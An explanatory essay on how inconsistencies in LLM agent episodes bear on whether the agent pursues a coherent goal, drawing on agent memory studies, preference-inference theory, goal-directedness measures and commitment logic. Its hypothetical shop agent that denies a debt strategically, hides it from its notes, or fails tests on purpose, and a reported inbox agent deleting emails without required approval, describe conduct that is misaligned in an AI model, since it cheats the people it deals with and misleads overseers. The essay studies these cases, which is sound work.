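# State-tracking slips as evidence about whether an AI agent pursues a coherent goal

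## What a state-tracking slip is and why it might say something about goals

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. People use agents to write software, answer customers and sort email. An episode is one continuous run of an agent on a task, from first instruction to stop, and it can last for hours. A state-tracking slip is a point in an episode where the agent's words or actions conflict with a fact, commitment or role it adopted earlier. For example, an agent may make a promise and later act as if it hadn't, rely on one price in the morning and another in the afternoon, or start to write as if it were somebody else.

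An agent working towards a goal has reason to keep track of the facts and promises its work depends on, so such slips may suggest that it has no coherent goal. They don't prove it, because people with firm goals also forget things. The explanation matters because a confused agent needs better records and timely reminders, while an agent that pursues an unwanted goal needs retraining or fewer powers, since better records would only make it more effective.

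### How an agent keeps track of anything

A language model takes in text and produces text. It carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the program around it has to supply the history each time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt that contains standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces its final message. When an agent "remembers" something it wrote days earlier, that is normally because the text is still in the prompt.

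The prompt cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for current Claude models and warns that recall gets worse as the window fills. Long tasks use a lot of text. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), one coding model averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of software tasks, though that total presumably counts the history again each time the program resends it.

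Some material disappears even earlier. Many models write out private reasoning before they answer. With some older Claude models, Anthropic's software removes that reasoning from the history once the user sends a new message, along with any intention that appeared only there.

When the transcript nears the limit, the program usually performs compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version, often a summary written by a language model. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session. The agent also cannot tell that anything is missing. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) makes this point about errors in general, and it applies fully to promises, because a summary that omits a promise looks the same as a summary of a history in which no promise was made. Outside observers may be unable to tell either.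 By January 2026, the shorter version that Codex used included an encrypted item, so an observer could not simply read it to see what had been kept.

Agents can also keep written notes outside the context window and read them back later, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) recommends for long tasks. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, April 2026) put twelve models in charge of a simulated startup for a year of game time. The program kept only the latest 20 turns of the transcript, so a model's only lasting memory was a scratchpad, whose contents were inserted into its instructions at every turn. Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. The study divides staying coherent into a sequence of steps (perceive, record, retrieve, act consistently), and different models failed at different steps.

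### A promise to a supplier

In one example of a forgotten commitment, an agent runs a small shop. On Monday a supplier delivers $400 worth of coffee, and the agent emails to say that it will pay on Friday. On Friday the shop's account holds $600. The agent spends $500 of it on shelving, and when the supplier writes to ask about the money, the agent replies that the shop owes nothing.

In the same week, the agent could instead change a fact. It does pay on Friday, but it sends $40 and calls this the agreed price, although nothing has happened since Monday to alter the price. Or its persona could shift. All week the agent has written as the shop's manager, and on Friday it answers as though it were the human owner, back from holiday and unaware of any arrangement about coffee. The three kinds of slip overlap, because the agent writing as the owner has also lost track of the promise.

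Paying on Friday is what psychologists call a prospective memory task, which means remembering to do something at the intended time. Language models have trouble with even simple versions of it. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested three models on more than 8,000 prompts that gave a formatting instruction and, in some cases, a problem to solve. Compliance with the instruction fell by 2 to 21% when the model also had a problem to solve. It fell most for instructions that came due at the end of the answer, such as a required closing phrase, and hardly at all for instructions to avoid something. These tests involved no compaction, and the instruction was still in the prompt, so a model can evidently miss a commitment that is still in its context. Real commitments are often less explicit than a formatting rule. *TriggerBench* (2026) tested constraints that nobody had flagged for later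 and found that models struggle to act on them without an explicit cue. Strong reasoning models caught more of them, but some tended to remind the user constantly.

### Four readings of the unpaid bill

Goal-directedness, informally, is the degree to which an agent's pursuit of some outcome explains and predicts its behaviour. Suppose an observer assumes that the shop agent is trying to make a profit, and correctly predicts from this that it will order extra milk before a holiday and stop stocking a biscuit that nobody buys, without being told to do either. The agent is goal-directed to the extent that the assumption allows such predictions. Researchers also have formal measures, but the informal idea is enough to distinguish between the explanations of the missing $400.

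Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons for caution about judging goals from behaviour alone, and both apply to the shop. An agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. A system with an unwanted goal may behave well, or fail a test on purpose, when that helps it.

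On the no-goal reading, the agent slipped because no stable goal was guiding it. It wrote a courteous promise on Monday because that kind of text tends to follow a delivery note, and it didn't follow through on Friday because the latest text in the transcript was a shelving catalogue. If so, its errors should not consistently favor any one outcome. The same agent might pay one supplier twice and never pay another. A reminder would probably produce a payment, since it would then be the latest text, but the agent would be just as likely to break its next promise.

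On the lost-information reading, the agent keeps its goal, but a belief it needs is missing or false. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that was clearing out a user's inbox under a standing condition that it get approval. Compaction dropped the condition, and when the user asked the agent to carry on, it deleted ten emails without approval. On a test set of conditions that real users had given to coding agents, no compaction setting retained more than 28.6% of them. For the shop, this reading predicts that slips cluster after compactions and that the agent's other choices on Friday make sense for a business with no debts. It also predicts that the agent will pay if it is shown Monday's email, and that it will keep later promises as long as they stay in its context.

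Alternatively, the agent's goal may have changed (the changed-goal reading). After several days of reading catalogues and writing to carpenters, the agent may be trying to furnish a beautiful shop rather than run a profitable one. If so, reminding it of its promise should make much less difference, because it can quote the promise accurately and still order the shelves. Its other decisions should also favour furnishing the shop over making a profit.

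On the strategic reading, the inconsistency itself helps the agent reach its goal, because denying the debt saves $400. The sign of this is that the agent loses track of what the shop owes but never of what customers owe the shop. Its own ledger may still list the $400 on the day it denies the debt by email. If reminded, such an agent might well apologise, pay, and try the same thing on a supplier who seems less likely to chase payment.

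A reminder is a weak test because developers train these models to do what people ask, and "you promised to pay us today" is close to a request. An agent could pay under any of the four readings. A cleaner test would be to put Monday's email back into the transcript without comment, then see whether the agent pays this bill and keeps its next few promises.

The readings can also overlap. In the inbox case, compaction dropped a condition and also recast the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When an agent's goal is a piece of text in the prompt, a bad summary can replace the goal, and then "lost its information" and "changed its goal" describe the same event. One way to separate them is to restore the original text. If the earlier behavior returns, the problem was missing information. A strategic agent might even cause its own memory loss by leaving an awkward debt out of its notes.

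Loss of information cannot explain every slip, either. In one *YC-Bench* run, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, wrote a rule in its scratchpad on turn 7 to take one task at a time, then accepted four on turn 8. The scratchpad was part of its instructions at every turn, so the rule was still available to it. *YC-Bench* describes a gap between reasoning and execution, which seems to support the no-goal reading. But the standing instructions also told every agent to "run multiple tasks concurrently when possible". Sonnet may have dropped its own rule to follow that instruction, in which case the lapse looks much more like obedience. It was still a bad business decision. Sonnet averaged about seven concurrent tasks over that run, and many failed because too few employees were working on them.

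### Slips and mistakes in people

Psychologists have classified similar human errors for decades. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, reviewed roughly 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. In one example, a driver means to stop at the fish store, but the route is nearly the same as the route home, so the driver takes the usual turn out of habit and arrives home without any fish. Norman's classification explicitly excludes errors in setting goals and making decisions.

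James Reason's 1990 definitions cover that other half. The University of New Mexico's course page *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes him as defining slips and lapses as failures in storing or carrying out a plan, whether or not the plan was any good, and mistakes as failures of judgement in choosing the objective or the means to it. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who uses the wrong formula for the dose has made a mistake.

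Reason's later chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* classifies actions first by whether the person had a prior intention to act. If there was none, the action was involuntary and does not count as an error. If there was an intention but the actions did not go as planned, it was a slip or lapse. If the actions went as planned but did not achieve the desired outcome, it was probably a mistake.

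The shop agent's unpaid bill is clearly a lapse only on the lost-information reading, where the agent had an intention and lost it. On the no-goal reading, it had no intention to lose. On the strategic reading, everything went to plan, and an agent whose goal has changed is also doing what it now means to do. Calling the episode a "slip" in the psychologists' sense would therefore settle the main question in advance. The term "state-tracking slip" has to stay neutral, meaning only a conflict between earlier and later conduct, whatever the cause.

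The human comparison is also limited because people who forget an intention often keep an uneasy sense that they ought to be doing something, as *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* describes. An agent whose summary omits the promise may have no such cue. Norman remarked that when somebody forgets both the act and the intention, little remains to alert the person or an onlooker. An AI agent's operator is better placed than that onlooker, because the operator can save the full transcript and compare Friday's record with Monday's even when the agent cannot.

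### Consistency within a run and between runs

That check concerns in-run consistency, which is agreement between the parts of a single episode. Cross-run consistency is agreement between separate episodes started from the same task. Both differ from the error rate, which is how often the agent gets something wrong.

Suppose the owner starts ten copies of the shop agent from the same Monday, with the coffee bill due on Friday, and five copies don't pay it that day, an error rate of 50%. All ten may have promised to pay on Friday, and five forgot. Or five may have promised to pay on Friday and done so, while the other five told the supplier on Monday to expect the money a week late and kept to that. In the second case, no copy contradicts itself, though the copies disagree with one another. The error rate is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

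Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a repeated mistake. If all ten copies promised to pay a bill and all ten forgot, that share would be zero. The cause could be a settled preference for keeping the money, but a summariser that always drops dates would produce the same ten unpaid bills.

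## What can be inferred about goals from inconsistent behaviour

### How far one slip should move an observer

Suppose an observer is considering two explanations for the shop agent's unpaid bill, no stable goal or lost information, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Using invented numbers, say an agent with no stable goal would fail to pay with probability 0.5, and an agent that keeps its goal but loses information would fail with probability 0.4. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under each. The failure to pay therefore changes the odds of lost information against no stable goal from 1:1 to 0.4:0.5, or 0.8:1, which lowers the probability of lost information from 50% to 44%. The change is small because the failure was fairly likely under both explanations.

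The observer then puts Monday's email back into the transcript, and the agent pays. Payment had a probability of 0.9 if the agent had lost information and 0.3 if it had no goal, so the odds of lost information against no goal triple from 0.8 to 2.4. The probability of lost information is now 2.4/3.4, or about 0.71. Most of the useful evidence came from the agent's behaviour after the slip.

That result depends heavily on the 0.3. Training might make even an agent with no stable goal compliant enough to pay with probability 0.7 once it sees the email. The final figure would then be 0.51, and the observer would have learned almost nothing.

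Counting slips doesn't necessarily help, because the same count can support opposite conclusions depending on whether the slips had a common cause. Suppose an agent misses five bills, and two explanations start out equally likely: it lost information, or it decides each bill at random. If the misses are independent under both explanations, each one multiplies the odds of lost information by 0.8, and after five misses its probability has fallen from 50% to 25%. But one bad summary might drop the whole list of bills. Then the probability of missing all five is 0.4 if the agent lost information, but only about 0.03 if it decides at random, and the probability of lost information rises to 93%.

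The strategic explanation is harder to rule out. An agent that denies debts to save money might fail to pay with probability 0.4 and pay with probability 0.9 when shown the email. These probabilities are the same as for an agent that has lost the information, so no amount of this kind of evidence can distinguish the two explanations. The observer needs evidence that would differ between them, such as whether the agent also forgets what customers owe the shop.

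Every probability here is based on an assumption about how an agent with a given goal and weakness would behave. It would help if an observer could infer those assumptions from the behaviour itself.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer cannot, in general, infer what an irrational agent wants from its behaviour. The paper's motivating case is an AI system that watches a human to learn what the human wants, but the mathematics applies to any agent. The paper divides an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, a rule for what the agent does in every situation, and contains all the agent's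 rationality, forgetfulness and bias. The observer sees the policy and tries to infer the planner and the reward function from it.

If an observer makes no assumptions about an agent's planner, the agent's behaviour can't rule out any goal. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output that policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann list three "degenerate" ways to split up a policy, and all of them fit the coffee shop perfectly:

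- The reward is zero everywhere and the planner is just a list of what the agent does. The agent wants nothing.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The agent wanted to make the promise on Monday and wanted to break it on Friday, so it never made a mistake.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. The agent hates everything it does and gets every choice wrong.

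Any sensible account of an agent's goal has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. For example, an agent that competently seeks profit behaves exactly like one that seeks losses and gets every decision backwards.

A preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule these out, because they are already simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Applying a planner to a reward produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The mirror image adds only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish profit-seeking from loss-seeking.

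The claim that the sensible account is *more* complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, and the argument for it is looser. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so a sensible account contains judgements that aren't in the policy. These comparisons of complexity also depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer has the code "0". The result needs a language that can express a handful of basic operations briefly.

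The argument probably also applies to language models, because an exact description of everything a model would do is extremely long, and a few lines about its goals barely change that length. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that penalizing running time as well as length doesn't fix the problem.

More observation doesn't solve the problem either, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. For the shop agent, that includes what it would do after every possible reminder and compaction. So however many reminder tests an operator runs, the results alone are compatible with any goal.

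Still, many practical questions are about the agent's policy, not its goal. For example, the operator can test whether the agent would pay if the email had stayed in its prompt, and the answer is the same under every compatible account. It is harder to establish whether the agent *wanted* to pay, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust it with a job that nobody can test in advance.

To answer that, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, assumptions about rewards or planners that observation can't supply. People make these all the time and largely share them, which would explain why they often agree about one another's motives. With the shop agent, an observer might assume that it doesn't systematically pick the worst option, that a missing record causes mistakes only about the thing recorded, and that its goal is more likely to be the one in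 its instructions than shelving for its own sake. The 0.4 and 0.9 in the Bayesian example come from assumptions like these. They seem reasonable, but two observers who start from different assumptions can reach different conclusions from the same transcript without either making an error.

Looking inside the agent may help identify its goal. In an appendix to the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money, in which case she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above one half. Or she may love Bob and want him to win big, in which case she takes his confidence as a sign of a great hand and calls if she thinks her own chances are below one half. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but they produce the same action.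 Someone who could read Alice's algorithm could tell which goal she has, as long as its variables mean what their names suggest. The same condition applies when researchers judge an AI agent's actions against beliefs they decode from its activations.

### Inferring goals and failings together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows how much an observer can infer about an agent from its behaviour by making some assumptions. The agent walks around a small grid that contains a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. A program uses the route to infer what the agent likes, what it believes and how it plans, all at once.

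The program is limited to a small family of possible planners, in which the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility). The agent acts at random when α is 0 and nearly always does what it thinks best when α is very large. It can have false beliefs, such as that the noodle shop is open when it is closed. It can also be inconsistent over time, because it divides the value of an outcome *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how impatient it is. People who discount like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then change their minds on day 30 and take the $100. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee the change of mind, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

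In this family, α is never negative, which rules out an agent that gets everything backwards. This is a mild normative assumption, and the rest of the family involves stronger ones.

In one episode, the agent takes the shortest route to the vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. If the store's two branches are equally good, an optimal agent would have
either gone to the closer branch or kept walking to the cafe. The program infers that the agent is either very noisy or naive about temptation. If it is naive, it must value the cafe more than the donuts, because it set off towards the cafe, but not by enough to resist the donuts when it passed the store.

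In another episode, the agent takes a long route to the cafe. It may be avoiding the donuts, or it may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The second explanation only makes sense if the agent also likes noodles, so an observer has to infer its beliefs and preferences together. The same is true of the shop agent that sends its supplier $40 instead of $400. That payment makes sense for an agent that both believes the price is $40 and wants to settle its debts.

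Evans and colleagues then compared the program with human judges. They told 120 people that the agent knew the relevant facts, showed them its earlier visits to the cafe, and asked them to rate several explanations. People rated giving in to temptation highest for the donut episode and avoiding temptation highest for the long detour. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. For both routes, their top three explanations matched the program's, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation. So the background information changed which explanation people favoured, even though the routes were almost the same.

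In the third experiment, the agent chose donuts in two episodes and the cafe in one. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, and 27 of the 50 human judges (54%) agreed. A version of the program that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could only explain the cafe visit as noise. The human result is weak, though, because such a small majority could easily be chance.

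A deeper limit is that the agent in these pictures had no real preferences to discover, so agreement with human judges shows that the program's assumptions match people's, not that they are right. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard as a priority.

An operator who wants to do the same for an AI agent can read the agent's context, which leaves less guesswork about what it could have known. However, a model can miss an instruction that is still in its prompt. The operator would also need a rule for how this kind of agent fails, equivalent to hyperbolic discounting. Studies of dropped conditions and forgotten formatting instructions are a start, but the rule would still have to allow for plans that the agent rightly drops after learning something new.

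### Choosing the situations the agent faces

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what an observer can learn about an agent's rewards by choosing its environment. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. One is a harmless difference in units, since doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the agent's choices. The other arises when meaningfully different rewards lead to the same behaviour in the current environment, and a different environment can expose the difference.

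In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square called *x*. It may want only *x*, or it may also want *y*, which lies on a shortest path to *x*. The observer moves the walls and finds that the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away. The observer can conclude that the agent also wants *y*, and can use the distances to estimate roughly how much.

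If the observer can design any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The observer first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between many pairs of states in each experiment. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst, and the observer adjusts the odds until the agent values the gamble and the state equally.

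Amin and Singh also simulated a more realistic case, in which the observer can only move walls on a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. After 25 mazes picked to be as informative as possible, the largest error in the estimated rewards was 0.27. With random mazes, the error was 0.97 at best, and no method that used a single maze got it below 5.

The same idea works for the coffee shop. Suppose Monday's delivery note offers $50 off for paying on Friday and warns that the supplier will otherwise stop delivering. An agent that denies debts to protect its profits would then have good reason to pay, but one that has lost the note would not pay, because it has lost the offer along with the debt. The offer has to be in Monday's note because a later message would remind the agent of the debt. To check whether the bill goes unpaid because the agent likes shelving,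 the operator could take away the catalogue and see whether the agent still doesn't pay.

But the guarantees don't cover an agent that slips, because they assume optimal behaviour in every maze. For this reason, Armstrong and Mindermann added irrationality as a further source of ambiguity, which testing the agent in more environments won't necessarily remove. Good experiments can distinguish between interpretations of the behaviour, but only if somebody has already specified them, including how each kind of agent tends to fail.

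Even a perfectly rational agent with a fixed goal can be hard to predict. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) considered an agent that does whatever its world model, or internal representation of the situation, implies is best. They assumed that this model is right about the effects of the agent's actions in the environment where people have watched it. They then asked whether the agent's past behaviour lets an observer rule out any action in a new environment.

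The running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It knows exactly how well each one works and how patients' blood pressure varies with the results. It then starts treating patients who also take another drug, which holds their blood pressure at one level. Two world models fit all the earlier data equally well. In one, B succeeds for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%, while in the other, B succeeds for 40% and A for 80%. The earlier data show only that B's success rate minus A's is between −0.4 and +0.8, so the observer can't say which treatment the AI will prefer.

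Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out an action in a new situation. Roughly, it helps if the new situation was already common in the old data. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the range of possible actions. If the agent knows that something has changed but not what, the observer cannot rule out any action, whatever the record of past behaviour.

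The analysis also covers an agent that has picked up a proxy for its intended goal. If the AI's measure agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy by the intended measure, the lowest possible advantage for B falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended goal, the agent's behaviour puts no limits on the advantage.

A surprising action in a new situation is poor evidence that an agent's goal has changed. Suppose the shop agent has paid every bill for a month, then misses one when the supplier moves to a new invoicing system. The agent may always have had a false belief about electronic invoices that never mattered before. A change in behaviour is better evidence of a changed goal when the agent has already met the same situation. State-tracking slips come fairly close to this, since we compare the agent with its own earlier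 conduct. But the situation is never quite the same, because the transcript is much longer by Friday than it was on Monday.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A different approach is to pick a goal and measure how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formalises this as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The measure builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict what it does.

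First, the analyst writes down the candidate goal as a utility function *U*. For each level of success that an agent could reach, there is a policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. These policies assume that the agent pursues *U* with some degree of competence, and nothing else. The analyst finds the one that best predicts the agent's actual choices and compares it with guessing at random:

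MEG = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *q* ranges over the as-random-as-possible policies for *U*, *d* is the action taken at a decision, *s* is the information available at that point, and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all decisions in an episode, and E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

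Take the simplest case, in which the agent has two options at every step and one of them serves the goal. The best predictor simply matches the agent's own success rate. If the agent picks the goal action 90% of the time, the score per step is

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ 0.53 bits.

An agent that always picks the goal action scores 1 bit, and one that flips a coin scores 0. An agent with a 70% success rate scores about 0.12 bits. Going from 90% to 70% cuts the score by more than three quarters, a much larger proportional drop than in the success rate.

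The bits measure the evidence for the goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Ten decisions typically give odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of the goal for the 90% agent, but only a little over 2 to 1 for the 70% agent. It can therefore take a long time to distinguish a moderately slip-prone agent from a random one.

None of this explains why an agent slipped. Suppose the shop agent must pay whichever of two suppliers is due each day, and its success rate falls from 90% to 70%. Its choices may have become more random. It may have started to underpay one supplier deliberately on the 30% of days when this saves the most money. Or it may be as reliable as before when it has the note about who is due, but the note is missing half the time and it has to guess, which gives (90% + 50%)/2 = 70%. All three cases score 0.12 bits if the analyst measures the choices against who was really due.

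In the case of the missing notes, the analyst can do better by counting only what the agent could see. The agent then scores 0.53 bits on days with a note and 0 on days without one, because without a note it can't know which payment is better. The average is about 0.27, more than twice the uncorrected score for the same payments. But to make this correction, the analyst must already know that the notes were missing, which is most of what the analyst wanted to find out.

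MEG also gives an agent that reliably avoids a goal as high a score as one that reliably achieves it. A shop agent that never paid the right supplier would therefore get a full 1 bit per step for "pay the supplier who is due". MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign on such scores, but they omit it for simplicity.

In tests on a small grid where wind can push an agent over a cliff, the measure of goal-directedness fell towards zero, as expected, as the agent's moves were made more random. It also fell when the target area was made bigger, even though the agent still played perfectly, because a bigger target is easier to reach. For the same reason, keeping an easy promise is weak evidence of a goal. The score also depends on which goal is tested. A fully predictable agent scores the maximum for the goal of "doing exactly what it does", while a strongly goal-directed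 agent scores low if nobody tests for the goal it pursues.

Goal-directedness may not be an objective property. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that any measure of it only shows how well a particular formal model fits a system. That seems right about MEG, whose score for the same payments depends on how the analyst describes the agent's information. This dependence matters less when the analyst uses the same description to compare an agent before and after a change.

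### Separating effort from ability

MEG gives a low score to an agent that wants the goal but can't reach it, which is the confusion that Arghal and colleagues warn about. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tackled it by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved if it had fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

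Suppose the shop agent makes $400 a week, random decisions would make $100, and an agent with its skills should make $500. Its score is (400 − 100)/(500 − 100), or 0.75. A less skilled agent that could make at most $400 would score 1 for the same profit.

The tests used simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by 10% of the block's height. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. A third task added the building itself, with a 20% chance that any action would go wrong and a 20% chance that a distracting passage from Wikipedia would appear. The last task combined everything.

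Everitt and colleagues also tested the parts of each task separately, for instance by asking a model only to find the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations for each setting to estimate how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in isolation. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded, in March and April 2025. Each model attempted every task from 30 random starting points, with three, four and five blocks.

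Most of the models performed below their own abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when finding the height was part of a bigger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor tower anyway. Similarly, an agent in the simulated startup broke its own one-task rule a turn after writing it down.

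Memory is an obvious possible explanation, because the combined tasks produce longer transcripts. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single long transcript. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length wasn't the whole explanation, although Gemini 1.5 Flash struggled with long transcripts in some settings.

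The models may have pursued the goal only weakly, or they may have pursued something else as well. For example, developers may have trained them to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early does well by that standard. The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what its abilities predicted.

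The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. No model built the towers perfectly on the task with random disruptions, but these two still had very high scores because they built about as well during the larger task as they did when building was the whole task.

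## When dropping a commitment is reasonable

An observer who counts every abandoned plan as a slip will include plans the agent was right to abandon. To tell slips from justified changes of plan, the observer needs an account of how firmly a coherent agent should stick to what it has said it will do. Philosophers and AI researchers worked on this question together in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when they designed agents around explicit beliefs, goals and plans rather than language models.

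### Why agents make plans and stick to them

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people don't leave every decision to the last moment. Thinking takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday can look for a way to the airport, turn down anything that clashes with the flight, and tell their spouse when to expect them.

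This only works if the intention is fairly stable, so Bratman makes not reconsidering the default. Some new beliefs override that default, such as the belief that I can't do what I intended. Others don't, such as another reason to do what I was already going to do. The difficult cases are in between. In Bratman's example, a person who has decided to go to the theatre finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. The higher price might justify a change of plan, but rethinking takes time and effort and can upset other arrangements. It can therefore be reasonable to go ahead with a plan that one would have dropped on reflection.

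People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan. They rely on habits, which Bratman judges by their long-run results, including whether others can depend on the person. The one exception is when changing the plan is obviously worth the trouble and the person has no special reason to distrust that judgement. They should then reconsider the plan regardless of their habits.

People can reasonably drop a commitment once carrying it out is pointless, but Bratman suspects that this may not apply to machines. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you really intend to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have no reason left to drink. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that you should be the kind of person who drinks it anyway, because only that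 kind of person gets the money. Bratman disagrees about people, because they can see in the afternoon that drinking is pointless. But a designer who wants an artificial agent to do well in the long run can build in whichever habit works best. A shop that buys coffee on credit is in a similar position. Paying may bring no further benefit once the coffee has arrived, but suppliers only give credit to shops that pay.

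### Definitions of commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990) formalized this idea in logic in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*. Their central concept is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes *p* is not yet true, wants *p* to become true, and will keep wanting this until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

The same researchers call this very strict standard fanatical commitment. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) adds an escape condition *q* to the definition, which is the agent's reason for having the goal. The agent may also drop *p* if it comes to believe that *q* is false. If the shop agent wants to pay the supplier only because the shop owes money, it can stop trying once it learns that the supplier has cancelled the debt. An instruction to switch goals when some figure passes a threshold works in much the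 same way.

The definition depends on what the agent believes, so an agent that wrongly believes it has paid the supplier can drop the goal without breaking the rule. But if the promise is no longer in its context, the agent doesn't believe that the bill has been paid or can't be paid, so dropping the goal breaks the rule.

Wanting something persistently is also not enough to achieve it. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) reviews Munindar Singh's criticisms of the theory, including his objection that one of its theorems makes an agent's goals come true even if the agent never tries to achieve them. For example, an agent could copy "pay the supplier" into its notes every day and never send the money.

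*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three strategies for keeping an intention. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it no longer believes that success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only while it still has the corresponding goal. Suppose an agent intends to pay a supplier, but the supplier closes down and leaves nobody to pay. The blind agent keeps trying to pay, while the single-minded agent stops. The open-minded agent might stop even if the supplier were still in business, if it no longer cared about settling debts. The paper also describes an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen.

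Cohen and Levesque's agent has to believe that success is impossible before it gives up, while Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent only has to stop believing that success is possible, which losing a record could cause. Rao and Georgeff's proof that a single-minded agent will eventually believe it has succeeded therefore needs extra assumptions, including that the agent doesn't forget relevant beliefs as it acts. AI agents often fail to meet that assumption after their history is compacted.

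### How often to reconsider

How often an agent should reconsider its commitments depends partly on how quickly the world changes. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes while new holes keep appearing. According to Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, their "bold" agent reconsidered only when it had finished with its current target, their "cautious" agent reconsidered at every clock tick, and the agents in between reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks.

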